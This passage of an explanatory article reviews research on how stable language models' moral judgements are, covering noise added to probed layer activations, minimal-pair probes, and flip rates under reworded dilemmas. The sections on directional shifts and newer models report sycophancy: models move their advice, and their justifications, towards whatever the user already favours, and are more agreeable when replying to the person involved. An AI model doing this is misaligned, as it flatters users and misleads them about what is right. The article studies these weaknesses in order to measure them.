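# Testing how stable a language model's moral judgements are under noise, in its text and across its layers

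## Judgements, layers, probes and noise

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Many people now ask these programs for moral advice, and researchers want to know how stable the models' moral judgements are. One way to test this is to slightly disturb the text a model receives, or the numbers it computes from that text, and see how much disturbance it takes to change the judgement.

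The sentences "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman" differ in one word, which makes the first morally loaded and the second neutral. They form a minimal pair, which is two sentences that differ as little as possible except in the property under test. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses 240 such pairs, including this one. To find out whether a model treats the two sentences differently, a researcher can give each one to a chatbot and ask whether she did wrong. The answer is the model's stated judgement. The researcher can instead use the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing a sentence, to train a small, separate classifier to tell morally loaded sentences from neutral ones. The classifier's output is the probed judgement.

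A chatbot's answer about betrayal is an opinion about betrayal, but the classifier only sorts sentences with moral content from sentences without it, so the two need not agree. A correct result for "She betrayed the woman" means that the activations contain some information about this difference, not that the model would condemn the betrayal. Calling the classifier's output a "judgement" is therefore loose shorthand.

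### Inside the model

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Most of the layer-by-layer measurements below come from OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2. It has 16 layers and 2,048 numbers per token at each layer (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*).

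A layer does not replace the list it receives. It computes something from the list and adds the result on. If h₄ stands for the numbers that leave layer 4, and F₅ for the computation in layer 5, then

h₅ = h₄ + F₅(h₄)

and the same holds at every other layer. The numbers that leave layer 5 are therefore the original embedding plus everything that layers 1 to 5 have added. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: each layer takes information from it and writes information back, and what one layer has written stays there unless a later layer removes it. This has a consequence for anyone who compares layers. If a classifier succeeds on the activations of layer 10, the information may have come from layer 10, from any layer before it, or from the embedding of the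 word "betrayed" itself. Success at a layer shows that the information is available there, and leaves open where the model computed it.

The classifier in these studies is nearly always a linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study what the individual layers of a network contribute. The probe multiplies each of the 2,048 numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and labels the sentence moral if the total is above zero and neutral if it is below. Training adjusts the weights to get as many labels right as possible. Researchers use a simple classifier because a more powerful one might learn the moral distinction itself, whereas a linear probe can succeed only if a flat boundary already separates the activations for the two kinds of sentence. Reblitz-Richardson averages the activations over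 all tokens of a sentence, trains one probe per layer on four fifths of the pairs, and tests it on the rest.

The choice of sentences matters as much as the choice of classifier, because if most of the moral sentences described violence, a probe could score well by detecting violence. Reblitz-Richardson therefore took 40 pairs from each of six categories: care/harm, fairness/cheating, loyalty/betrayal, authority/subversion, sanctity/degradation and liberty/oppression. The categories come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of the concerns behind human moral judgement. They serve only to balance the test sentences, so the method doesn't depend on the theory being true of people or models. The pairs come from a pool of 1,200 that the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from handwritten examples, with automatic checks on length, duplicates and stray moral vocabulary. In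 an earlier version of the set, some "neutral" sentences accidentally carried moral content, and the results for liberty/oppression were unstable until Reblitz-Richardson removed them.

Ai2 publishes OLMo-2 1B both as a base model and as an assistant. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may follow a moral question with another question or a scrap of dialogue instead of a verdict. The assistant version was trained further to reply to users, and its model card, Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct*, gives a chat format with separate markers for the user's and assistant's turns. Stated judgements therefore come from assistants. Probed judgements can come from either kind of model, but the ones discussed here come almost entirely from base models, so a result about stated judgements may not hold for probed ones, or vice versa.

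A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from one moment in its training. For OLMo-2 1B, Ai2 ran the early part of training again and released 37 checkpoints as *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, one for every thousand steps from 0 to 36,000. A step is one update of the model on a fresh batch of text. The checkpoints cover about 76 billion tokens, roughly the first 2% of the 4 trillion or so that Ai2 used to train the finished model.

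Gaussian noise consists of random numbers drawn from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero. The noise level, σ, is the standard deviation, so about two thirds of the numbers lie between −1 and 1 at σ = 1, and between −10 and 10 at σ = 10. To disturb a layer, a researcher draws a separate random number for each of its 2,048 coordinates and adds it to that coordinate's value. The disturbance is equally likely to point in any direction, so it has no built-in tendency towards "moral" or "neutral".

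### Three ways to disturb a judgement

The easiest test changes only the text, not the model. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 personal conflicts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. They had one language model rewrite each story in eleven ways and had four others (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) judge the results. Some rewrites changed a trivial detail such as the weather, and others retold the story in the third person. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict changes. A verdict can also change when the input stays the same, because the model picks its words partly at random, so Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also ran every original story three times. The flip rate between these identical runs is the self-consistency floor,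 and a rewrite that produces no more flips than this floor gives no evidence that the rewording affected the verdict.

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can run this test, including on commercial systems available only through an API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another. The test measures how much the model's advice depends on how a person tells the story, but it does not show how the model gets from the question to the answer.

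Adding noise to stored activations tests how clearly each layer separates the two kinds of sentence. The model processes each sentence once, and the researcher saves the activations of every layer and trains the probes on clean copies. The researcher then adds noise to the saved activations of the test sentences, at rising levels of σ, and counts how many sentences each layer's unchanged probe still sorts correctly. A layer's critical noise is the smallest noise level at which accuracy falls below a set threshold, so it is high for a robust layer and low for a fragile one. Because the model has already finished processing the sentences, the noise reaches no later layer and changes no answer, so the test doesn't directly measure the model's behaviour. Computing the activations requires the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. Following the result through training also requires checkpoints,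 which is why this work relies on OLMo.

A researcher can also add the noise while the model is computing, so that every later layer works with corrupted activations, and then observe the output. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) did this with facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. They measured how far the probability of the right completion, "Seattle", fell. They then restored the clean activations at one place at a time to see which places brought the answer back.

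Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, add noise after every layer, repeat the run many times and record the top prediction each time. In their tests on image classifiers, a typical photograph of a horse was still labelled "horse" in most runs even at σ = 0.2, while the label for an unusual one soon changed to "bird" or "airplane". Neither study concerned morality, but Reblitz-Richardson's toolkit *DeepSteer* includes a moral version, which poses a moral question, scores the expected completion and records how far the score drops when noise is added at each layer in turn. These tests show whether the output depends on the part of the model that the noise has damaged. They require access to the weights and a way to alter the computation midway.

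Rewording a story and adding noise to a model's activations give different information, even though rewording changes the activations too. Ren and colleagues explain that a change in the input can move the activations only to places that some input could produce, which make up a small part of the space, while noise can move them anywhere. Noise can therefore test a wider range of activations, but its results need caution because a model may collapse under a disturbance that no text would ever cause. A verdict can survive every rewording and still fail under noise, or hold up well under noise and still change when the story shifts from first to third person.

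### Why probe accuracy was not enough

Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy at each layer and call a property "encoded" wherever the accuracy is high. This is a reasonable summary of a single finished model, but Reblitz-Richardson found that it fails over the course of training. The figures below are averages over the 16 layers of OLMo-2 1B.

| Training step | Mean probe accuracy |
|---|---|
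| 0 | 58.6% |
| 1,000 | 73.1% |
| 4,000 | 94.2% |
| 10,000 | 94.6% |
| 15,000 | 95.8% |
| 20,000 | 94.8% |
| 36,000 | 95.3% |

Nearly all of the rise happens by step 4,000. The test set has 48 pairs, or 96 sentences, so each sentence accounts for about one percentage point at a given layer. The later changes therefore amount to one or two sentences per layer.

Most of the layer-by-layer evidence on moral judgements comes from this one author's 2026 papers, which study small base models of the OLMo family, and it should be treated as early results that have not yet been replicated. The plateau has independent support. *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained probes on all 32 layers of 360 checkpoints of a different model, with 7 billion parameters. The probes tested for five properties, including whether a statement was true and whether it was toxic.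 Their accuracy rose early in the model's training and then only fluctuated.

Accuracy can stay flat while the model is still changing, because it counts only whether a sentence's activations fall on the right side of the probe's boundary, regardless of their distance from it, which is called the margin. Suppose that "She betrayed the woman" sits barely on the moral side at step 4,000 and well inside it by step 36,000. Accuracy is the same at both steps. Noise would separate the two cases, since a small random push is enough to carry the sentence back over the boundary at step 4,000 but not at step 36,000. A flat accuracy curve could also mean that the model has stopped changing in this respect. A second measurement was added because accuracy alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, though the changes it detects are not necessarily moral learning.

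*DeepSteer* also offers noise as one of several tools for telling deep alignment from shallow alignment, where alignment means making AI systems act as people intend. Deep alignment is acquired in pre-training, the long first phase in which a base model learns to predict text, and shallow alignment is added afterwards. Developers usually teach a model how to behave late, in the training that turns a base model into an assistant, and a common worry is that this training changes the model only superficially. The *Deep Value Benchmark*, which tests whether models learn values or only surface preferences from examples of human choices, argues that a system that has captured the deeper values is likely to carry human intentions over to new situations, while one that has captured only superficial patterns may misbehave there. On this view, moral distinctions that a model learned early and from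 many kinds of text should have wide margins, while those added late should fail under slight noise.

Testing that prediction would mean measuring both kinds of training. Apart from one small fine-tuning experiment, Reblitz-Richardson's noise measurements cover only the pre-training of base models. Even a clear difference between the two kinds would not show whether resistance to random numbers has anything to do with holding a value.

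## Changing the text and counting changed verdicts

A test that changes only the text has five steps:

1. Choose moral cases and ask the model for a verdict on each.
2. Run each case again, unchanged, and count how often the verdict changes anyway. This gives the self-consistency floor.
3. Edit each case in a way that keeps the moral conflict the same.
4. Ask for a verdict on the edited case and count the changes. This gives the flip rate.
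5. Compare the flip rate with the floor.

The study of Reddit conflicts by van Nuenen and Sachdeva includes all five. They used posts from January to March 2025, which were recent enough to be less likely to appear in the models' training data. For each post, a model had to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or answer that more information was needed. They ran the original post three times and used the verdict that came up at least twice as the reference. They dropped the 40 posts on which all three runs gave different verdicts.

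Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the edited versions but did not judge them, because models may favour text they wrote themselves. Surface edits removed a background sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as "The weather that day was unusually warm for the season". Persuasion edits added a cue about who was to blame, and viewpoint edits retold the whole story. Two people checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict, although one noticed unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8. The four models gave 129,156 judgements on edited stories and 35,268 on the originals.

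| Model | Floor | Surface edits | Persuasion cues | Change of viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

### Why a 7.5% flip rate may mean nothing

Suppose a model judges 1,000 stories. It gives the same verdict every time on 850 of them and chooses between two verdicts at random, with equal probability, on the other 150. A researcher now adds a sentence about the weather to every story, and the sentence has no effect on the model's judgements. The 850 clear stories keep their verdicts, but about half of the 150 uncertain ones differ from their reference verdicts by chance. That makes about 75 flips in 1,000 stories, or 7.5%, even though the added sentence caused none of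 them.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that their surface edits stayed within this kind of noise. Their average supports this, but the comparison is less strict than it appears, because their floor counts a story as unstable if any of three runs disagrees, whereas a flip compares one new run with the majority of three. In the imaginary example, three coin tosses disagree three times out of four, so the floor would be about 11%, while chance alone would produce a flip rate of 7.5%.

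A calculation that is not in their paper corrects for the difference. If a model gives one verdict with probability p and another with probability 1 − p, and q = p(1 − p), then three runs disagree with probability 3q, and a fresh run differs from the majority of three with probability q(1 + 4q). The second probability is always between one third and two thirds of the first. For GPT-4.1, which has a floor of 3.9%, chance alone should therefore flip between 1.3% and 2.6% of verdicts, but surface edits flipped 7.3%. The corrected range is 2.1–4.1% for Claude, 3.3–6.5% for Qwen and 4.5–8.9% for DeepSeek. Only DeepSeek's surface flips could all be due to chance. The other three models seem to have changed a few verdicts in every hundred because of an irrelevant detail. A fourth run of each original story, compared with the same reference verdict as the edited versions, would have made the correction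 unnecessary.

The example also explains where flips occur. For 200 stories, van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran the original 15 times and computed the normalised entropy of the verdicts,

NE = −(1 / log 5) Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of runs that gave verdict k. It is 0 when all runs agree and 1 when all five verdicts come up equally often. Stories with high entropy flipped about twice as often under editing as stories with low entropy. The correlation between entropy and flips ran from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek in the main text of the paper; the abstract gives 0.37 to 0.71.

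Verdicts flipped most often when the model had first blamed no one (54.0%) or everyone (50.6%), and least often when it had blamed the other party (8.9%). These figures are too high to fit the paper's overall flip rate of 12.4%, so they must have been counted differently, and the ranking is safer to use than the numbers. Verdicts are least stable in ambiguous cases, where it is debatable whether a changed verdict is a fault.

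### Changing the narrator and the answer format

Changing the viewpoint flipped 24.3% of verdicts, far above any version of the floor. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that for 37.9% of the stories, the verdict stayed the same under the surface edits but flipped under a new viewpoint. They conclude that models treat the narrator's perspective as morally informative.

Differences between the prompts may explain some of the changed verdicts. For an original post, the model had to judge whether the writer was "the asshole", using the forum's abbreviations as answers. For the retold versions, the prompt no longer mentioned the forum, and the answers became labels such as "At_Fault". A person can be at fault without being an asshole, so the model had a slightly different question to answer. Retelling posts in the first person flipped 21.3% of verdicts, even though the originals were already in the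 first person and the edit mainly removed Reddit slang. Retelling them in the third person flipped 27.3%. The six-point gap may be closer to the effect of changing the narrator than the full 24.3%, although the labels also differed a little between those two versions.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested different answer formats on 1,200 original and edited stories. The usual format asked for a verdict and then an explanation. One alternative asked for the explanation first, and another moved the instructions into the system prompt, where a developer gives a model instructions separately from the user's message. These structured formats agreed with each other 67.6% of the time. On unedited stories, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions changed 22.5%.

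In another version, the model received the story without any instructions, and 55% of verdicts changed. Part of that figure is measurement error, because a second model had to sort the free-form advice into the five verdicts, and it agreed with human raters only about half the time. Still, the share of answers blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and about a fifth of the replies contained no verdict. A person who asks for advice in ordinary words may therefore get a much gentler response than the model would give on a benchmark.

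The samples are too different to compare these rates with the 7.5% for surface edits, so the comparison doesn't support the paper's conclusion that format matters more than anything in the story. Verdicts against the other party, the most stable kind, make up 55.6% of the full set but only a quarter of the 1,200 stories, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose equal numbers of each verdict. The format effect is large, but its size in everyday cases is unknown.

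Longer reasoning made verdicts only slightly more consistent across formats. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three structured formats on 67.8% of stories without extended thinking and on 69.2% with it. For DeepSeek, the figure rose from 58.6% to 61.3%.

### Relabelled options

Sensitivity to format can make a model appear to have moral preferences that it does not have. Kazuhiro Takemoto gave language models thousands of dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups, and reported which kinds of people the models preferred to save. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the work and found that "Case 1" favoured the older group about three times as often as the younger one. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to prefer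 saving older people.

Some models came close to doing that. When Oh and Demberg replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 7B nearly always either answered "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and its apparent preferences almost completely reversed. An assistant version of OLMo, the model family used for most of the layer-by-layer results, chose "Case 2" in 99% of dilemmas.

They then generated a balanced set of 50,000 dilemmas and put each one to four models in 16 formats. They varied the format by relabelling the options, swapping the order of the options, changing the punctuation between sections, or asking which case was better "for you" instead of "for autonomous driving".

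| Model | Answers changed by relabelling to (A)/(B) | Dilemmas with the same answer in all 16 formats |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.2% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.3% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.4% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.8% | 12.6% |

With two options, a model that guesses at random changes its answer half the time, so a rate near 50% suggests that the content had almost no influence. A rate well above 50% cannot come from guessing. One format changed 97% of Llama 2's valid answers, because the model had mostly chosen "Case 1" before and now always chose "(B)". The lower rates are harder to interpret because Oh and Demberg used a setting that makes answers partly random and did not report how often answers changed when the original prompt was run twice. Some of Llama 3.1's 19.8% may therefore be ordinary noise.

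To check whether the models were failing to follow the instructions, the researchers added cases with an obvious answer, in which the car either kills people or spares everyone. The larger models handled these reliably in every format. Their trouble was therefore specific to the dilemmas, which weakens Takemoto's conclusions about what the models prefer. These models are old, but the lesson about balancing the options applies to any multiple-choice test.

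### Repeated answers and stated confidence

A model with a low floor may still change its verdicts when the text is edited. Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters two kinds of question, ten times each. In one, the model read 40 short portraits of people and rated how similar it was to each. In the other, it chose between two actions in 1,613 everyday situations where two values conflict.

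Mistral 7B gave the same rating to every portrait in all ten runs, but after small changes to the prompt, only about a fifth of its ratings matched. GLM4-9B changed its rating of every portrait at least once but never changed its choice between two actions. Du and colleagues suspect that the number of options matters, since each portrait had six possible answers and each situation had two. A floor measured with one kind of question may therefore be useless for another.

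Their flip rates also need converting before they can be compared with those above, because a question counts as flipped if its answer changes even once in ten runs. If a model gave its usual answer to each question 95% of the time, about 40% of its questions would still count as flipped.

Free-text answers also showed instability that multiple-choice answers did not. When Mistral wrote its opinion of each portrait ten times, it kept the same stance on only 10% of the portraits. In the situations with two actions, no model kept its stance more than 58% of the time. Some of this instability came from replies that repeated the question without taking a position. In a separate test, a second copy of the same model argued against the first copy's choice. After one round, Llama 3 8B changed its chosen action in 91.9% of situations.

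Du and colleagues also had each model rate its confidence from 0 to 1. These ratings were mostly unrelated to how consistently the model repeated its answers. The correlations ran from −0.36 to 0.30, and most were close to zero. During the arguments, most models became more confident as the rounds went on. The confidence these models report is therefore a poor guide to whether they would give the same answer again, and running the question several times is a better one.

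### Edits that should and should not matter

A model that never changed its verdict would judge poorly, because some edits add information that a sensible person would take into account. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's edits range from plainly irrelevant to plainly relevant.

| Edit | Flip rate | Should it matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a sentence about the weather | 8.1% | No |
| Replacing forum slang and asking "Am I at fault?" | 21.3% | Hardly, though the question changes slightly |
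| Retelling the story in the third person | 27.3% | Arguably: it can alter how intentions come across |
| "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 11.6% | Perhaps: other people's opinions are weak evidence |
| "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" | 12.1% | Yes: it adds a fact about past behaviour |

Rewording a case can also change what it implies. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) tested decisions about which of two patients should receive treatment, and compared neutral with moralised descriptions of a patient's wealth, race or duties as a caregiver. The moralised descriptions raised GPT-5-mini's flip rate to nearly 100%. For GPT-5.2, they doubled the flip rate for wealth but barely changed it for caregiving. The facts stayed the same, but a moralised description also implies that a fact ought to count, and a model may reasonably take that as part of the request.

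Some researchers therefore also test whether a model changes its verdict when it should. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses changes of context that are known to reverse human judgements. A model that rarely changes its verdicts would do well on a test of irrelevant edits but badly on this one.

### Random changes and changes in one direction

Two edits with the same flip rate can have different effects. If an edit only flips uncertain verdicts at random, about as many stories should move towards blaming the narrator as away from it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found roughly this balance for surface edits. But when they changed the answer format, 1,715 verdicts went from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and only 395 went the other way.

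Persuasion cues also shifted verdicts in one direction, though not always the expected one. Telling the model that other people blamed the narrator raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Having narrators insist they had done nothing wrong also raised it, by 1.9 points. In one story, a man questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea when caffeine made her anxious. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, three of the four models went from blaming no one to blaming him.

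*Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) tested nine models on 27 linguistic variants of each sentence and found another lopsided pattern, in which most models changed "unfair" to "fair" much more often than the reverse. An overall flip rate would not show that rewording tends to make these models more lenient.

The most worrying shift in a verdict is towards whatever the user already thinks, which is called sycophancy. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) simulated 48,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The conversations covered 200 dilemmas with no obvious right answer, half about everyday life and half about decisions that an AI agent might face. In each one, a scripted user described the dilemma, gave one reason for an action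 and one against it, then asked what to do. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also one of the models tested, scored all the advice from −1 (definitely do not do it) to 1 (definitely do it). Its scores exactly matched those of human raters in 86% of a checked sample.

Irrelevant talk about the weather had no effect on the advice, while a relevant new fact moved it by as much as 0.66 points on average. When the user first said which action they favoured, advice from GPT and both Gemini models moved towards that view by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale. Claude's advice did not shift significantly. These averages are small, but the advice in individual cases moved by up to 1.5 points, enough to reverse a firm recommendation.

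The justifications changed along with the advice. Tennant and colleagues had a model search the replies for rationalising language, meaning reasoning that defends the user's preferred option, such as wording that would let the user go ahead with a clear conscience. This language appeared more often when the user had stated a view, and most often in the next reply. Tennant and colleagues call this moral deliberative sycophancy. It is harder to detect than a changed verdict because each reply can look well argued until someone compares it with the reply to a user who holds the opposite view. The evidence for it depends on a model's judgement of what counts as rationalising, which is less clear-cut than whether a reply recommends an action.

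The order of the two reasons mattered more than the user's opinion. Reversing the order flipped the advice for or against an action in 13% to 22% of cases, usually in favour of the reason that came last. The effect was significant only when the reasons arrived in separate messages. Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation once, at the least random setting, so there is no baseline rate of changes between identical runs to subtract from these percentages. The consistent lean towards the later reason is still good evidence that order has a real effect.

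A model can agree with a user without being sycophantic, since the user's own wishes can be a legitimate reason in a personal decision. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes three conditions for sycophancy: the user signals a belief or preference, the model moves towards it, and the model's answer becomes less honest, less independent or less likely to correct the user as a result. Flip rates can establish the first two, but someone has to judge the answer's quality to establish the third.

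Random and directional instability can also respond differently to training. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers trained a model on moral argument using rewards that the model gave itself. After training, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of highly ambiguous cases, down from 14.3%. But its tendency to side with whichever party told the story barely changed, from 45.3% to 44.0%, and it accepted the user's framing slightly more often. A developer who tested only option order would have seen a clear improvement and missed these other results.

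### Tests on newer models

Tests from 2026 give a mixed picture of whether newer models are steadier. The most careful treatment of noise comes from Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, who put nine leading models in the role of agents that must act. In one scenario, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak, but its instructions are to wait for legal review before it intervenes. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at five levels of severity and ran every combination 100 times. They then measured how much the rate of intervention varied between paraphrases and subtracted the variation expected from chance:

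variance due to wording = s² − p(1 − p)/100

Here s² is the observed variance between the five paraphrases and p is the average rate of intervention; a negative result counts as zero. If a model intervenes half the time, chance alone gives the rates a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The largest gap between paraphrases, across 135 combinations of model, scenario and severity, was 99 points. The same model intervened almost always under one wording and almost never under another. Chance cannot explain this gap, but as the most extreme case it does not show the typical effect. No model behaved coherently in all three scenarios.

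*ABHBench* (2026) found much less instability when it changed the order of the options. Most of the models it tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed no significant order effect on moral choices. The exceptions were two reasoning models, o3 (9.6%) and o3-mini (8.9%). All the models were more stable on moral choices than on other kinds.

More reasoning reduced the bias from answer format in at least one newer model. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) split the effect of the answer format into several components. With reasoning switched off, Claude Opus 5 had one component of −0.32, clearly different from zero. With reasoning at the maximum setting, all three reported estimates were within 0.03 of zero. But in Claude Sonnet 5, a low level of reasoning gave larger biases than none. The whole test used at most 18 dilemmas.

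The model's role affects verdicts in newer systems too. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared how seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the same behaviour when replying to the person involved and when assessing it independently. Their verdicts differed systematically, and the replies to users were more agreeable or more evasive.

A pattern across a group of verdicts can persist even when individual verdicts change from one wording to the next. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) measured how models' decisions shifted when a dilemma stated someone's gender or race, and found a difference between shifts in that person's favour and shifts against them. The difference remained when the researchers repeated the test with three other wordings on 20 dilemmas and six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

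## Adding noise to activations and finding where a probe fails

The noise test examines a model's internal layers, whereas flip rates describe only its answers. The test adds noise to each layer's activations and measures how much it takes for that layer's probe to fail.

Reblitz-Richardson published this protocol for moral content in June 2026 and has since revised it to include more noise levels and repeated draws of noise. The closest earlier method, Walking Noise (Borras, Klein and Fröning, 2022), also added Gaussian noise at single layers, but it measured how well the whole network still did its task. A probe tests a single distinction, here between moral and neutral sentences. All the experiments in the June paper took only about six hours on one laptop.

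### The sentences and the steps

The "moral" sentences in the standard set of 240 minimal pairs include both good and bad deeds, so the probe learns nothing about right and wrong. *Output Dilution* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives an example from the larger pool, "She reported her company's illegal dumping to protect the community", whose neutral partner has her reporting quarterly earnings to the board. These two sentences differ in several words, so not all the pairs are as closely matched as the one with "betrayed" and "greeted". Adding noise cannot settle whether a probe picks up anything beyond vocabulary.

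The test has seven steps:

1. Split the pairs. The probes train on 192 pairs (384 sentences), and the other 48 pairs (96 sentences) test them. Each category supplies 32 training pairs and 8 test pairs.
2. Run every sentence through the model once and save the activations of every layer. At each layer, average them over the sentence's tokens, so that a sentence of any length becomes one list of 2,048 numbers.
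3. Train one linear probe per layer on the clean training activations, in 50 passes over the data.
4. Measure each probe's accuracy on the clean test activations.
5. Add Gaussian noise to the saved test activations at σ = 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, and measure the accuracy of the unchanged probe at each level. Some later runs add 30 and 100.
6. Repeat every level with ten different draws of noise and average the ten accuracies.
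7. Record the smallest σ at which this average falls below 0.6. Half of the test sentences are moral, so guessing gives 0.5, and the threshold lies a tenth above chance.

In symbols, the critical noise of layer ℓ is

σ*(ℓ) = min { σ ∈ S : A(f, h + ε) < τ }, with ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here f is the layer's trained probe, h is the layer's saved test activations, A is the accuracy, S is the list of noise levels and τ is the threshold of 0.6. N(0, σ²I) is Gaussian noise drawn independently for every coordinate. If accuracy never falls below the threshold, the protocol records the largest level tested as the critical noise. The model's fragility profile lists the critical noise of each layer, from first to last.

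Anyone who repeats the test with the released toolkit should check which sentences it uses. The description of *DeepSteer* version 0.1.0 gives an older method, which matches 300 moral sentences by word count with neutral ones about cooking, weather, sports or gardening. A probe can tell many of the moral sentences from the neutral ones by topic alone. Reblitz-Richardson warns that such shortcuts survive noise easily, so a layer can look robust because the probe detects whether a sentence is about people. Critical noise measured on the older sentences is therefore not comparable with critical noise measured on the 240 pairs.

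### What critical noise measures

A short calculation from the definition shows what σ* measures. The numbers in it are illustrations, not measurements from a model.

Write w for the probe's weights and b for its constant, so that it answers "moral" when the total w · h + b is positive. Let y be +1 for a moral sentence and −1 for a neutral one. The signed margin of sentence i is then

mᵢ = yᵢ (w · hᵢ + b) / ‖w‖

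where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. This is the sentence's distance from the probe's boundary, positive if the probe classifies the sentence correctly and negative if it does not. Noise adds w · ε to the total. A weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers is itself Gaussian, and after division by ‖w‖ its standard deviation is exactly σ. The noisy sentence therefore lands on the correct side with probability Φ(mᵢ/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Averaging over the n test sentences gives

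expected accuracy at noise level σ = (1/n) Σ Φ(mᵢ/σ)

This equals the clean accuracy when there is almost no noise, but as the noise becomes very large, every term approaches one half and the probe does no better than chance.

The number of coordinates does not appear in the formula. At σ = 1, the noise on 2,048 coordinates has a length of about 45, but nearly all of it moves the sentence parallel to the boundary. The part that moves it towards or away from the boundary has a typical size of 1. Random noise is therefore a mild test relative to its length. A push aimed straight at the boundary would flip the sentence every time, even if it were only slightly longer than the margin.

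If all sentences have the same margin m, accuracy reaches the threshold when Φ(m/σ) = 0.6. Since Φ(0.253) = 0.6,

σ* = m / 0.253 ≈ 3.95 m

Real margins differ from sentence to sentence, but when they are small compared with σ*, the critical noise is still about four times the average margin. A weakness of this measure is that it barely depends on how the margins are spread. Suppose every sentence in one layer has a margin of 1, while in another layer half have a margin of 0.1 and half have 1.9. Their critical noise is almost equal, at 3.95 and 3.84. Yet at σ = 0.3, accuracy is still practically 100% in the first layer and has dropped to 82% in the second. The full accuracy curve shows that half the sentences in the second layer lie close to the boundary, which σ* alone does not. Reblitz-Richardson's code saves this curve for every layer.

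### Margin and redundancy

Reblitz-Richardson describes critical noise as sensitive both to the margin and to redundancy, meaning that the layer represents the same distinction in many places. The formula shows how the two are connected. Suppose that one coordinate is +a for every moral sentence and −a for every neutral one, and that no other coordinate helps. The margin is a. Now suppose that k coordinates carry the same signal and the probe gives each of them a weight of 1. Their contributions add up to ka, the weight vector has length √k, and the margin is

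ka / √k = a√k

The signal adds up across the copies, while the independent noise partly cancels out. A hundred copies therefore raise the margin tenfold, and the critical noise rises by the same factor. A single coordinate with a signal ten times as strong would have the same effect, so σ* does not distinguish a strong signal from a redundant one, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges.

Copies help only if the probe uses them, so a probe that put all its weight on one of the hundred coordinates would still have a margin of a. The probes in this protocol have 2,049 adjustable numbers and only 384 training sentences, so many different boundaries can separate the training data, and training may produce one with a narrower margin than the layer allows. Critical noise therefore depends on the particular probe as well as the layer. In the main runs of the June paper, Reblitz-Richardson used a single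 split of the 240 pairs and did not fix the probes' random starting weights. Training each probe several times, on different splits, would show how much σ* varies with the split and the starting weights.

The margin also depends on the scale of a layer's activations. If every activation were ten times as large, σ* would be too, but the moral and neutral sentences would be no easier to tell apart. Comparisons between layers therefore need a correction for scale.

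### Rounding on a coarse grid

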